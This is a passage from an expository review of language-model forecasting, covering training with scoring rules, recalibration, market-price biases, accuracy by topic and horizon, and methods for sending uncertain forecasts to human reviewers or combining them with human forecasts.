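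The improvement transferred only partly to the yes-or-no questions that Dai and colleagues used. OpenForecaster had a Brier score of 0.157 there, compared with 0.185 for the model it was trained from. Platt scaling lowered the score to 0.141 and the calibrator lowered it to 0.136, so recalibration is still worthwhile for a model that has already learned from outcomes. In separate tests of logical consistency, violations fell by 15% overall, but forecasts for an event and its opposite became less consistent, with their average violation rising from 0.043 to 0.063. A reviewer who uses such contradictions as a warning sign may find that training has changed how often they occur.

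### The choice of scoring rule

Turtel and colleagues trained models using five different strictly proper scoring rules as rewards, and the results differed, although in theory any such rule should teach a model to give calibrated probabilities. The rule that concentrates its penalties near 50% did worst, with a calibration error of 0.095, only slightly below the untrained model's 0.110. The other four rules gave errors between 0.043 and 0.057.

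This may be because the rule concentrated near 50% hardly rewards accuracy near 0% or 100%. The Brier score spreads its weight evenly across probabilities, so a tenth of it falls above 90%. The concentrated rule puts less than a hundredth of one percent there. A model still gets the highest expected reward by reporting its actual estimate, but it gains almost nothing by learning whether an event has a 92% or a 99% chance, and a reviewer would accept either forecast without checking.

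Differences between the better rules are less certain. Turtel and colleagues trained the model three times with the log score and three times with the Brier score. The average calibration error was 0.043 for the log score and 0.066 for the Brier score, but the worst log-trained model had a higher error (0.063) than the best Brier-trained model (0.059). The average AUC was the same for both scores.

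Training also seems to make repeated runs agree more. Taking the median of five runs lowered the untrained model's Brier score by 0.0073, but the log-trained model's by only 0.0026 and the Brier-trained model's by only 0.0038. Since taking the median helps by reducing spread, the variance between runs probably fell by about half or more. A builder who flags questions by spread would therefore need a lower cut-off after training, because the old one would flag too few.

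### Learning from outcomes or from other forecasts

The thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* describes models trained on the outcomes of resolved questions, with access to old versions of Wikipedia pages. The models consistently ended up assigning every question a 50% probability, the opposite of overconfidence, so their predicted errors could not be used to rank the questions.

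The thesis attributes the poor result to noise in single outcomes and tests this explanation with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model was rewarded based on the correct number. For another, a random draw turned the number into a yes or a no, so an answer of 70 became "yes" 70% of the time. After 512 examples, the model trained on correct numbers got about 75% of the answers right, and the one trained on random draws about 65%. A model rewarded only for using the right format reached about 67.5%, so training on the random draws seems to have slightly reduced accuracy.

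These experiments used the division that Bereket and Leskovec warn about. In a note added to the thesis in October 2026, the author says this weakens the results based on outcomes. The division normally pushes forecasts to extremes, so it doesn't obviously explain why a model would get stuck at 50%. But OpenForecaster and Turtel and colleagues' models did learn from outcomes, using thousands of questions and no division, so the collapse is not inevitable.

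Market prices worked better as targets. The thesis trained small Qwen models on the prices of 512 Polymarket questions, and afterwards they agreed with the market more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Eight of the 1,024 news summaries prepared for the experiments contained the current price or a figure close to it, which is too few to explain the result. The thesis did not score these models against outcomes, so the result does not show that their forecasts were more accurate. Dai and colleagues did score their calibrator against outcomes. With Claude's forecasts, it had a Brier score of 0.125 when they trained it on human forecasts alone and 0.127 when they trained it on outcomes alone.

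Other people's forecasts are useful training targets because they are much less noisy than outcomes. If the best available probability of an event is 80%, the outcome varies around it with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. A crowd forecast that is typically off by 10 points is as informative as about 16 outcomes, provided its errors don't all go in the same direction. A model trained to match a crowd will also copy any overconfidence the crowd has, so a reviewer who relies on the model's uncertainty will have no reason to check the overconfident forecasts.

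## Choosing which questions to forecast by topic, horizon and evidence

People can also decide which forecasts to trust without a confidence estimate from the model, by using facts they know about the question before it resolves. These include its topic and type, the time left, the number of relevant news articles the system found, and the current market price or crowd forecast. An analyst checks which of these features are associated with large errors on resolved questions, then writes a rule such as "accept forecasts about sport and review those about finance". Such rules take almost no effort to apply, and a reviewer can see why a question was flagged.

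### A system that could skip questions

The best-known test of such rules dates from 2024, when language models were much weaker forecasters. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that searched the news and averaged six forecasts from two versions of GPT-4. They tested it on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms, at up to five dates per question. They compared its forecasts with the platform's crowd forecast on the same date. The crowd was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.149 compared with 0.179 for the system.

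They then let the system skip questions, as human forecasters do. On an earlier set of 840 questions, the system had done best relative to the crowd under three conditions, which became the rules for submitting a forecast:

- the crowd's forecast is between 30% and 70%;
- the date is one of the first three of the five;
- the search has found at least five relevant articles.

| Rule | Forecasts kept | Questions kept | System | Crowd |
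|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 51% | 56% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| First three dates | 66% | 100% | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| At least five articles | 84% | 94% | 0.175 | 0.142 |
| All three | 22% | 43% | 0.240 | 0.247 |

(The paper's text has 66% for the early dates and its table has 84%, the same figure as for the article rule, so the table probably contains a copying error.)

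With all three rules applied, the system's Brier score was 0.007 better than the crowd's. Halawi and colleagues call this difference significant because it exceeds 1.5 standard errors, but the usual threshold is about two, and they concede that their standard errors are probably too small. The system also won on questions where neither it nor the crowd did much better than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

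The system's lead over the crowd was much smaller on the new questions. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system scored 0.199 on the earlier questions against the crowd's 0.246, a lead of 0.047, but it led by only 0.002 on the new ones. The earlier questions had all resolved before June 2023, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the answers in training, and the researchers had also tuned the system on those questions.

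### The crowd's uncertainty and the system's

Under the first rule, the system forecasts the questions on which the crowd is unsure and leaves the rest to the crowd. This need not conflict with the plan of giving uncertain questions to people, because the rule uses the crowd's uncertainty, whereas deferral normally uses the system's.

The first rule drops forecasts where the crowd's probability was below 30% or above 70%. On these, the table implies scores of roughly 0.05 for the crowd and 0.12 for the system. In this experiment, replacing the system's forecasts with the crowd's would therefore have removed more than half of the system's error where the crowd was confident, but none where it was unsure.

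Halawi and colleagues' system rarely gave a probability below 5%, even when the evidence called for one, which they suspect was a side effect of safety training. If it gave 30% to an event that the crowd put at 3%, a reviewer who sorted forecasts by the system's uncertainty would find one that people could improve a lot. But she would also find forecasts of 30% that the crowd agreed with, which people could do little to improve. Because the system's probability is the same in both cases, she can't use it to tell them apart. She could use the crowd's forecast, but where one already exists, she can adopt it directly without further review.

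### Low error and advantage over a rival

A rule can lower the system's average error just by picking easy questions. For example, the article rule lowered it from 0.179 to 0.175, which would look like a small success on a risk-coverage curve, but the crowd's error fell further, so the crowd's lead grew from 0.030 to 0.033. The rule about the crowd's forecast raised the system's error by a third but closed the gap with the crowd.

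The results by topic show the same thing:

| Topic | System | Crowd | Crowd's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare and biology | 0.074 | 0.063 | 0.011 |
| Security and defence | 0.174 | 0.129 | 0.045 |
| Sports | 0.175 | 0.171 | 0.004 |
| Economics and business | 0.198 | 0.147 | 0.051 |
| Arts and recreation | 0.221 | 0.146 | 0.075 |

The system had almost the same error on sport and on security. The crowd was hardly more accurate than the system on sport, but its error was about a quarter lower on security. The system's scores alone therefore give no reason to treat the two topics differently. Halawi and colleagues warn against strong conclusions about single topics because the samples are small.

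A forecaster can also be worse than its rival everywhere and still be useful. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) distinguishes whether a model should replace an existing forecast from whether it can improve it. Suppose a market gives 70% to each of 200 events. A model gives 50% to half of them, of which 65% happen, and 90% to the other half, of which 75% happen. The market scores 0.21 and the model 0.23. But moving the market's forecasts a quarter of the way towards the model's changes them to 65% and 75%, which lowers the market's score to 0.2075.

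In general, let $g$ be the existing forecast, $f$ the model's and $o$ the outcome. The best combination is $g + \lambda(f-g)$ with

$$\lambda = -\frac{\text{average of } (f-g)(g-o)}{\text{average of } (f-g)^2}$$

The numerator measures whether the model's forecasts tend to differ from the market's in the direction that would correct the market's errors. If they don't, $\lambda$ is zero and the model adds nothing, however large the differences are.

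Tiwari and colleagues tested four open models, without web search, on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. After recalibration, the best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the existing forecasts' score. Combining all four models with the existing forecasts still improved the score by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%), though this is only about 0.0025 in absolute terms. The models contributed more when a market had few traders or a crowd had few members. They contributed about half as much when the researchers showed them the existing forecast first.

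To find out where a language model is useful, a builder should probably look at how many people have already worked on the question. The evidence comes from fairly weak models answering old questions, and Tiwari and colleagues can't rule out that some outcomes were in the training data.

### What a market price says about difficulty

The crowd's probability was the only one of the three features in the 2024 rules that strongly separated large errors from small ones. The crowd's error was about 0.05 when it was confident and 0.24 when it was not. This matches the formula for a calibrated crowd's expected error, $p(1-p)$, which a reviewer can also apply to a market price.

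Prices need some correction first, because the same price can correspond to different probabilities in different topics. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices with outcomes in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, contracts trading at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather. A forecaster who repeats a price of 75 cents as a 75% probability should therefore expect a squared error of about 0.12 on a political question and 0.22 on a weather question, although $p(1-p)$ is 0.19 for both.

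Prices a month or more before a contract closes tend to be too close to 50%, while prices in the final hour show no such tendency on average. Le estimates that a political contract priced at 70 cents one week before it closes has about an 83% chance of paying out. Part of the reason may be that buyers' money is tied up until the contract settles, as *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) argues. If buyers could earn 5% a year elsewhere, they would pay only about 95 cents for a contract certain to pay a dollar in a year, and that price would suggest a 5% chance that it won't pay.

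A reviewer who ranks questions by raw prices would therefore list too many distant political questions and too few about tomorrow's weather. Underconfidence in politics appears on both exchanges, so correcting for it is reasonably safe. Finer corrections are riskier, since Le attributes roughly half of the variation between topics, horizons and trade sizes to estimation noise.

### Accuracy by topic

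Several studies rank topics by how well language models forecast them. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2026, first released in November 2025), Karkar and Chopra started with about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold. They removed thinly traded markets and used a language model to filter out questions such as "Daily coinflip", which left 392. They then tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 150 of these, 25 from each of six topics. The table gives the share of correct answers for each topic, averaged over the four models.

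| Topic | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

With 25 questions, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 19 points. Averaging over models does little to reduce it because the models all answered the same questions. The gap between geopolitics and finance is too large to be luck, but most of the other gaps could be luck.

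The calibration figures are less informative. GPT-5's expected calibration error ranged from 0.09 on geopolitics to 0.26 on sports, but with 25 questions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model could show an error of nearly 0.2. GPT-4.1 seems to have reported confidence in its answer instead of the probability of "yes", as GPT-5.2 did on KalshiBench. It got 88% of the geopolitical questions right, so its Brier score on them could not have exceeded 0.34 if its probabilities had agreed with its answers, but the published score is 0.40.

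*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), a larger study, found smaller differences between topics. It tested six models without search on 3,000 Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models scored 0.123 to 0.166 on weather and 0.195 to 0.208 on sports.

Even that difference may reflect the questions more than the models' skill. In Le's Kalshi data, 24% of weather contracts and 41% of sports contracts resolved to "yes". A forecaster who always gave those percentages would score 0.18 on weather and 0.24 on sports, a gap about as large as the models showed. If Polymarket's questions are similar, the Claude models improved on the base rate by roughly the same amount in both topics. An analyst should therefore compare each topic's score with that topic's own base rate before calling the topic a strength.

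### When more news makes a forecast worse

For the second column of Karkar and Chopra's results, each model also received up to ten news extracts, all published before the question was created. News improved accuracy on finance and sports and reduced it on entertainment and technology. Accuracy over all six topics barely changed, from 64% without news to 62% with it.

Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news turned a right answer into a wrong one. The first question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13. Without news, a model answered "no", reasoning that few trading days were left for the index to climb that far. After reading headlines about record highs, it switched to "yes". On the second question, a model correctly answered that American tariffs on China were unlikely to exceed 150% by the end of June, then switched its answer because articles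 called such a rise likely. The third question was whether MATS, an academic programme, would open applications in March. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, also known as MATS, and the model answered about the trucking show instead.

These are chosen examples, so they don't show how common each mistake is, but they show a weakness in rules that count articles. The trucking show got plenty of coverage, so a forecast could have met a five-article minimum unless the relevance filter caught the mistake. A reviewer might do better to compare the forecasts made with and without the news, and look first at questions where the answer flipped.

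### Time left

Forecasts usually become more accurate as the resolution date approaches. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), an early benchmark, found this for both people and models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found it for newer models and market prices, but also found that some models beat the market only at longer horizons. Close to resolution, prices reflected breaking news sooner than the models' forecasts did. The models therefore had their lowest error when they were least competitive with the market, and a rule that accepted only short-range forecasts would have kept those least useful to someone who could already see market prices.

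Many questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date, and they resolve early only if it does. Halawi and colleagues give the example of a question about whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off by the end of April 2023, which opened on April 17 and resolved to "yes" on April 20. Nobody could have known on April 18 that two days were left. A rule that selects such questions by the time remaining must therefore use the scheduled closing date. Accuracy charts that count back from the actual resolution don't show how well that rule would work.

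Recent studies also disagree about which models suffer at longer horizons:

- In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), where higher scores are better, a trained 30-billion-parameter model fell from 56.4 on short horizons to 52.3 on long ones, while GLM-5.3, a larger general model, rose from 48.9 to 57.4.
- *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compared models with economists' consensus forecasts of official statistics. When the researchers scored the models' typical forecast from a day before the release instead of their last one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from slightly behind the consensus (−0.029) to well behind it (−0.132). GPT-5 barely changed.
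- *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested 28 models in a simulated world. More capable models forecast better at the shortest horizon (a rank correlation of 0.67) and worse at the longest (−0.42, with an interval from −0.72 to −0.02).

The last result so far comes from one simulation, and the upper end of its interval is close to zero. If it also held for real events, upgrading a model could make its distant forecasts worse.

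### Do people still lead on long-range questions?

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from early 2026, argues that AI systems do well on data-rich topics with short horizons, and that people keep an advantage where data are sparse and conditions are changing. The first claim has good support, since preliminary results from the Forecasting Research Institute showed 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions by July. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* guesses that bots are very slightly better in finance and people are very slightly better in everything else.

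The claim that people forecast long-range questions better than automated systems remains largely untested, because those questions haven't resolved. Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial systems and a human superforecaster whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. The systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and the superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is encouraging, but nobody can score the forecasts until 2040. The claim is a reasonable guess by a company that sells human forecasts, but it is not enough to base a deferral rule on.

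Good Judgment's own example of a human advantage is a short-range forecast. It reports that before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, its superforecasters held at 100% for an interest-rate cut, while the market stood in the low 90s and an AI system dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but a 90% forecast of an event that happens has a squared error of only 0.01, so a reviewer would have gained little by taking over that question.

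### How rules go out of date

A rule for choosing questions by topic or type may hold only for a particular system at a particular time. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros beat Metaculus's bot team by 23.2 points on numeric questions, a wider margin than on yes-or-no questions, so a builder could reasonably have decided to send every numeric question to people. By spring 2026, the bots led on numeric questions by 3.47 points, and the same rule would have sent people the only type on which they were behind. Both figures come from a few dozen questions at most, and part of the change may be chance, but a builder who made the rule in 2025 would have had no better evidence.

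One model's best topic can be the worst for another model from the same company. On the 34 geopolitical questions in the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102, its best result among topics with at least 20 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same questions, its worst result among those topics. The 2024 rule about the crowd's forecast also depended on a system that avoided extreme probabilities. Claude Opus 4.5 often gave extreme probabilities on KalshiBench, so a current system might well lose to the crowd on different questions and for a different reason.

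If a system forecasts only questions with enough relevant articles, its choice of questions depends on its search tools. In the 2024 system, GPT-3.5 rated each article's relevance and discarded those with low ratings. A stricter model would discard more articles, so the system would start skipping questions even though the available evidence had not changed.

Old questions can also mislead. Li and colleagues found that among questions resolved by the end of 2024, whose answers the Claude models could have learned in training, heavily traded questions were no harder for the models than others. Among newer questions, the heavily traded ones were harder. A builder who tested only on the older questions would wrongly conclude that heavily traded questions are as safe to forecast as others.

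Tiwari and colleagues limit the effect of small samples when they estimate how much weight each source of forecasts deserves. They make one estimate for each group of questions and another for all questions together, then mix the two. The group's own estimate gets a share of $n/(n+50)$, where $n$ is the number of resolved questions in the group. The same formula could be applied to errors. With 34 geopolitical questions, the topic's own score would count for 40%, and the expected error would be about 0.15 for Opus 4.1 and 0.21 for Opus 4.6, compared with overall averages of 0.183 and 0.192. A reviewer would still treat geopolitics differently for the two models, but her choice of questions would probably depend less on those 34 results.

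## Sending uncertain questions to people

A reviewer can reduce excess error but not irreducible uncertainty. The best systems now forecast about as well as skilled people, so taking over questions at random would not improve accuracy on average. The reviewer has to find the questions she will forecast better than the system.

### The gain from a review

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) gives a general rule for dividing work between an algorithm and people. For each case, the rule compares the algorithm's expected error with that of a person who spends a given amount of effort on it. Under this rule, people should work on the cases where their effort reduces expected error most, which may not be those where the algorithm is least certain.

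With the Brier score, the reduction is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the system's forecast, $h$ the reviewer's forecast and $p^*$ the best probability available to the reviewer. Irreducible uncertainty adds the same amount to both expected errors, so it cancels:

$$\text{gain} = (p-p^*)^2 - (h-p^*)^2$$

| Question | Best available probability | System | Reviewer | Predicted error, $p(1-p)$ | Gain |
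|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Overconfident forecast | 60% | 90% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Company accounts in a public register | 99% | 50% | 99% | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Reviewer's mistake | 80% | 80% | 60% | 0.16 | −0.04 |

On the coin toss, the system and the reviewer both give 50%, so review changes nothing. On the overconfident forecast, the system's expected error is 0.33 and the reviewer's is 0.24, so review reduces the expected error by 0.09. This reduction equals the system's predicted error only by coincidence. A reviewer who ranked questions by $p(1-p)$ would spend her time on the coin toss and accept the 90% forecast without review. She would also review the question about the company accounts, where she could reduce the error most, but she could not tell that question from the coin toss by the system's forecast, which is 50% for both.

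The time a review takes also matters. A six-hour review with a gain of 0.09 achieves less than three two-hour reviews with a gain of 0.04 each. The company accounts would come first on any list because checking the register takes two minutes.

The gain also depends on how much reviewers differ. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez prove in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) that estimating the gain from the experts' average forecast gives a biased result. Suppose experts' forecasts centre on the best available probability but typically miss it by 10 percentage points. Their average has no excess error, while a single expert has an excess error of 0.01. A manager who used a panel's average for the estimate but then sent each question to one member would overestimate the gain.

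### Where ranking by uncertainty works

Raghu and colleagues tested their rule on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm about 4%. The best division of the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, and leaving those to the algorithm freed doctors to review the others. If a clinic has enough doctors for an average of one per image and the algorithm handles 60% of the images alone, two or three doctors can review each remaining image.

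Raghu and colleagues ranked the images by $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the algorithm's probability of disease, to choose which ones to send to doctors. This beat full automation, and they did better still by predicting the algorithm's error and the doctors' error separately.

Sending uncertain photographs to doctors probably worked because each photograph has a settled diagnosis. When the algorithm's uncertainty about an image is high, several doctors can often work out the answer, which removes much of the expected error. People may be unable to remove any of the error on forecasting questions with the same predicted error.

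People's errors are largest on unpredictable events, which is also where a good system is least certain. According to Okati and colleagues, however, some earlier research on deferral applied a fixed penalty to each case the system handed over, regardless of what people did with it. This assumption also favours ranking by uncertainty, because if people's expected error were the same on every question, the questions with the largest system error would gain the most from being handed over.

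Predicted error still limits how much a reviewer can improve the forecasts. If a system is calibrated, its 97% forecasts have an average error of 0.03, so even a reviewer who knew every outcome could reduce error by at most 0.03 per question on average. For 50% forecasts, the limit is 0.25. A reviewer can therefore use stated probabilities to set aside questions where her review is unlikely to help much, but not to choose among the rest. She has to correct for overconfidence first, because it makes the limit look lower than it is.

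### Learning when to defer

In learning to defer, researchers train a system to decide which cases to hand over to people. Okati and colleagues prove that, for any given model, the best policy hands over a case when the model's expected error exceeds the person's by more than a threshold. The threshold is zero if people have time for every case and rises as they have less time. Okati and colleagues also show that if people are more accurate than the model on any group of cases, some division of the work beats full automation, even when the model is better on average.

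Nobody knows the model's or the expert's expected error in advance, so the policy has to be estimated from past cases with both a known correct answer and an expert's answer. Okati and colleagues identify which of those cases should have gone to the expert, then train a second model to imitate those decisions. Their method outperformed several alternatives in content moderation and in a scientific classification task.

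Individual outcomes are a poor guide to who forecasts better. In the overconfident example, the event happens 60% of the time. When it does, the system's forecast of 90% scores 0.15 better than the expert's 60%, and when it doesn't, the expert scores 0.45 better. The expert is better by 0.09 on average but scores worse on three questions out of five. A model trained to predict who will score better would therefore leave such questions with the system. It should instead predict the average difference in score, which takes a lot of data. Even if every question were exactly like this one, an analyst would need about 84 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the expert's advantage.

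The training set must also include people's forecasts on questions the system would normally keep. If experts see only forecasts between 30% and 70%, their records contain no evidence about whether they could improve a forecast of 95%.

Okati and colleagues add that when people take some of the cases, a model trained to do well on every case can do worse than one trained for the cases left to it. Most builders can't retrain a commercial language model, but they could fit their recalibration only to the kind of question the system will still answer.

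### A second person for disagreements

Another approach uses disagreement between a person and a model to decide how much human work a question gets. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version for yes-or-no answers in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. One person and a model answer separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person decides.

Let $p_H$ be the chance that a person is right and $p_M$ the chance that the machine is right. If all three answer independently, the accuracy of the procedure and the average number of people it uses are

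$$\text{accuracy} = p_H p_M + p_H^2(1-p_M) + (1-p_H)\,p_M\,p_H$$

$$\text{people} = 2 - \left[p_H p_M + (1-p_H)(1-p_M)\right]$$

The three terms for accuracy correspond to the three ways of reaching the right answer: the first person and the machine are both right, the machine is wrong but both people are right, or the first person is wrong but the machine and the second person are right. If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the accuracy is $0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826$, with an average of 1.38 people per question. A majority vote among three people, with the third called only to break ties, would be right 78.4% of the time and need an average of 2.42 people.

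Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting:

| | Hybrid Forecasting Competition | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 52 | 422 |
| People | 111, recruited on Mechanical Turk | 500, recruited on Prolific and Facebook |
| Machine | Statistical time-series models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Gain in accuracy over a three-person vote | 10.4 points (8.4 to 12.3) | 4.5 points (2.8 to 6.3) |

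The other four datasets covered skin cancer, faked videos and criminal rearrest. In all six, the procedure beat the three-person vote with 28% to 44% fewer people, and it also beat votes among 15 people. But in all six it was less accurate than the machine alone.

The formula shows what has to go wrong for this to happen. The final answer differs from the machine's only when both people disagree with the machine. The procedure therefore beats the machine only if two people who agree with each other against it are right more often than wrong. With accuracies of 70% and 80%, they correct a wrong machine on 9.8% of questions and overturn a right one on 7.2%, a net improvement of 2.6 points. The improvement disappears if the machine's accuracy reaches

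$$\frac{p_H^2}{p_H^2+(1-p_H)^2}$$

which is about 84.5% when people are right 70% of the time and 94% when they are right 80% of the time.

These limits assume independent answers, but in practice people often make the same mistakes. Berger and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as their accuracies would produce by chance and 1 when they always agree. If the two people in the example have a $\kappa$ of 0.5, the second often confirms the first one's mistake, and the accuracy falls from 82.6% to 76.3%. That is below the machine's 80% but above the 72.1% of an equally correlated three-person vote. The real data show the same ranking. A $\kappa$ of only about 0.2 is enough to eliminate the two people's advantage over the machine.

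In five of the datasets, people agreed with each other more than with the machine, and the difference was largest in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. When Berger and colleagues put the measured correlations into their model, it predicted that the procedure would beat the vote but not the machine in every dataset.

Expert forecasters might not lower a good system's accuracy as the online recruits in both forecasting datasets did. Berger and colleagues find that the procedure is most likely to beat both people and machine when the two are about equally accurate, as skilled forecasters and the best systems now are. But experts who read the same news as the system may agree with it too closely to help.

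The procedure has two drawbacks for dividing up forecasting work. First, at least one person must answer every question, so 1,000 questions would need 1,380 human answers at the accuracies in the example. Sending people only the most uncertain fifth would need 200. Second, the procedure produces a yes or no instead of a probability. In the forecasting data, Berger and colleagues counted every forecast above 50% as a yes.

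Users can adjust the probability above which the machine's forecast counts as a yes, which is useful when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If a user sets this cut-off at 10%, any forecast above 10% counts as a yes, and two people must then say no to dismiss the warning.

### Combining forecasts instead of replacing them

Averaging a reviewer's forecast with the system's can work better than replacing the system's forecast. If both typically miss the best available probability by the same amount and their mistakes are independent, averaging halves the excess error, while replacement doesn't reduce it.

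Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of benefiting from an AI forecast whose quality she doesn't know. She works out what the AI would typically forecast when she gives the number she did, then moves her number slightly up if the AI's actual forecast is higher than that, or slightly down if it is lower. They prove that a suitable small move lowers her expected squared error if the AI's forecasts are at least somewhat related to the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with hers. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is informative enough, or her own forecast noisy enough, to compensate.

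Most of this difficulty comes from not knowing how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder also show that someone who knows how her own forecasts and the AI's relate to the truth can benefit from any information the AI adds, even if the two sets of errors are positively correlated. A reviewer with a few hundred resolved questions can estimate that relationship instead of relying on a guarantee.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlations on 181 questions from ForecastBench, with 7,383 forecasts by human experts, and on 43 social science experiments in which people and models had predicted the size of an effect. They used GPT-5 for ForecastBench and GPT-5-mini for the experiments. In one variant, they asked the model for an "unreasonable" forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. The table shows average squared errors. "Rescaled" means they adjusted the human forecasts to fit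 the outcomes as well as possible.

| Data and prompt | Human | Human, rescaled | Model | Correlation of errors | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary | 0.514 | 0.154 | 0.451 | 0.963 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.514 | 0.154 | 0.216 | 0.498 | 0.153 |
| Experiments, ordinary | 0.0104 | 0.00524 | 0.0285 | 0.216 | 0.00510 |
| Experiments, contrarian | 0.0104 | 0.00524 | 0.0351 | −0.338 | 0.00490 |

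On ForecastBench, the model's errors were almost perfectly correlated with the human errors, and adding the model's forecast to the rescaled human forecast made no visible difference. Taken at face value, this result would be a strong argument against sending forecasts to people for a second opinion.

But the human error of 0.514 is more than twice the 0.25 that anyone would score by answering 50% every time. It is also hard to reconcile with Karger and colleagues' finding that superforecasters clearly beat the language models of 2024 on the same benchmark. Byun and Wilder don't explain the high error. A mix-up between percentages and fractions is an unlikely cause, because forecasts on a scale of 0 to 100 would have produced far larger errors.

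The contrarian prompt asked GPT-5 for an unreasonable answer, yet it reduced the model's error on ForecastBench from 0.451 to 0.216. On the experiments, the same prompt raised the error, as one would expect. One possible explanation is that many of the ForecastBench outcomes were reversed or matched to the wrong questions. That would also raise the correlation beyond what shared outcomes already cause, because a wrong outcome adds a similar error to both forecasts.

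The rescaled forecasts might contain very little of what the experts knew, because if 19% of the events happened, forecasting 19% every time would also score 0.154. Until someone checks the outcomes, the 0.963 is poor evidence about whether people and models make the same mistakes.

The experiments look more trustworthy. In them, combining the forecasts lowered the error by about 3% with the ordinary prompt and 6% with the contrarian one. These improvements are small and come from only 43 experiments, but their direction matches the theory. The best weights also varied with the topic. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, weights fitted on other topics gave about six times the error of weights fitted on that topic, while for several other topics the difference was slight. A reviewer who knows how far to trust a system's election forecasts may therefore need to reassess the system for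 commodity prices.

### What a reviewer may know

The strongest reason for human review is that people can have information that no search will find. Berger and colleagues cite Choudhary and colleagues, who distinguish digital data, which AI systems can use, from experience that only people have, and argue that combining the two works best when both matter. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance that a product will ship by June, and an engineer who knows that a part has failed its tests gives 20%. If 20% is the correct probability, using her forecast lowers the expected squared error by 0.36. Yet the system's own predicted error of 0.16 would have put the question in the middle of the reviewer's list. A manager looking for such questions would do better to ask which staff know something about each one than to sort by probability.

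Clarifying ambiguous rules can also bring large gains. In the question about OpenAI's stock-market filing, the answer could depend on whether a confidential filing counts. Suppose the chance of a yes is 90% if it does and 10% if it doesn't, and both readings are equally likely. A system that accounts for both readings should give 50%, and a reviewer who asks the organisers can expect to gain $0.4^2 = 0.16$. A system that treats confidential filings as counting will give 90%, so its forecast will look confident despite the ambiguity. If the organisers then say that confidential filings don't count, the gain is 0.64. A reviewer can look for unclear wording before she sees any forecast.

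A question can be worth reviewing even when the expected gain in accuracy is small, if a rare error on it would do great harm. If a wrong forecast on one question would do a hundred times as much harm as on another, the reviewer should multiply the expected gain from reviewing the first question by 100 before ranking it. A review is also more useful when it could change a decision. Suppose a company buys insurance against any event with a chance above 10%. Correcting a forecast from 3% to 12% leads the company to buy insurance, though it improves the expected Brier score by only 0.008. Correcting one from 90% to 60% improves the expected score by 0.09, but the company buys insurance either way.

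Raghu and colleagues allow for stakes differently, by giving the algorithm's errors more weight than people's. This suits an organisation that finds machine errors harder to detect or to defend. The weighting can also send people questions on which they cannot improve the forecast. If the system's errors count double, a coin toss has a weighted gain of $2 \times 0.25 - 0.25 = 0.25$, though the forecast is still 50% after the review.

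Some organisations need a person to be accountable for each decision, even if that person doesn't improve it. Berger and colleagues mention the European AI Act and professional guidelines, and note that in their procedure at least one person has always supported the final answer. Accountability is a legitimate reason for review, but a manager should budget for it separately. Otherwise, the hours spent signing off forecasts will look like a failed attempt to improve accuracy.

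### Anchoring on the system's number

All these gains depend on reviewers forming their own view. A reviewer who first sees the system's figure of 90% may adjust too little from it (anchoring). Berger and colleagues cite studies in which people followed bad advice from AI systems and ignored good advice. They also cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone.

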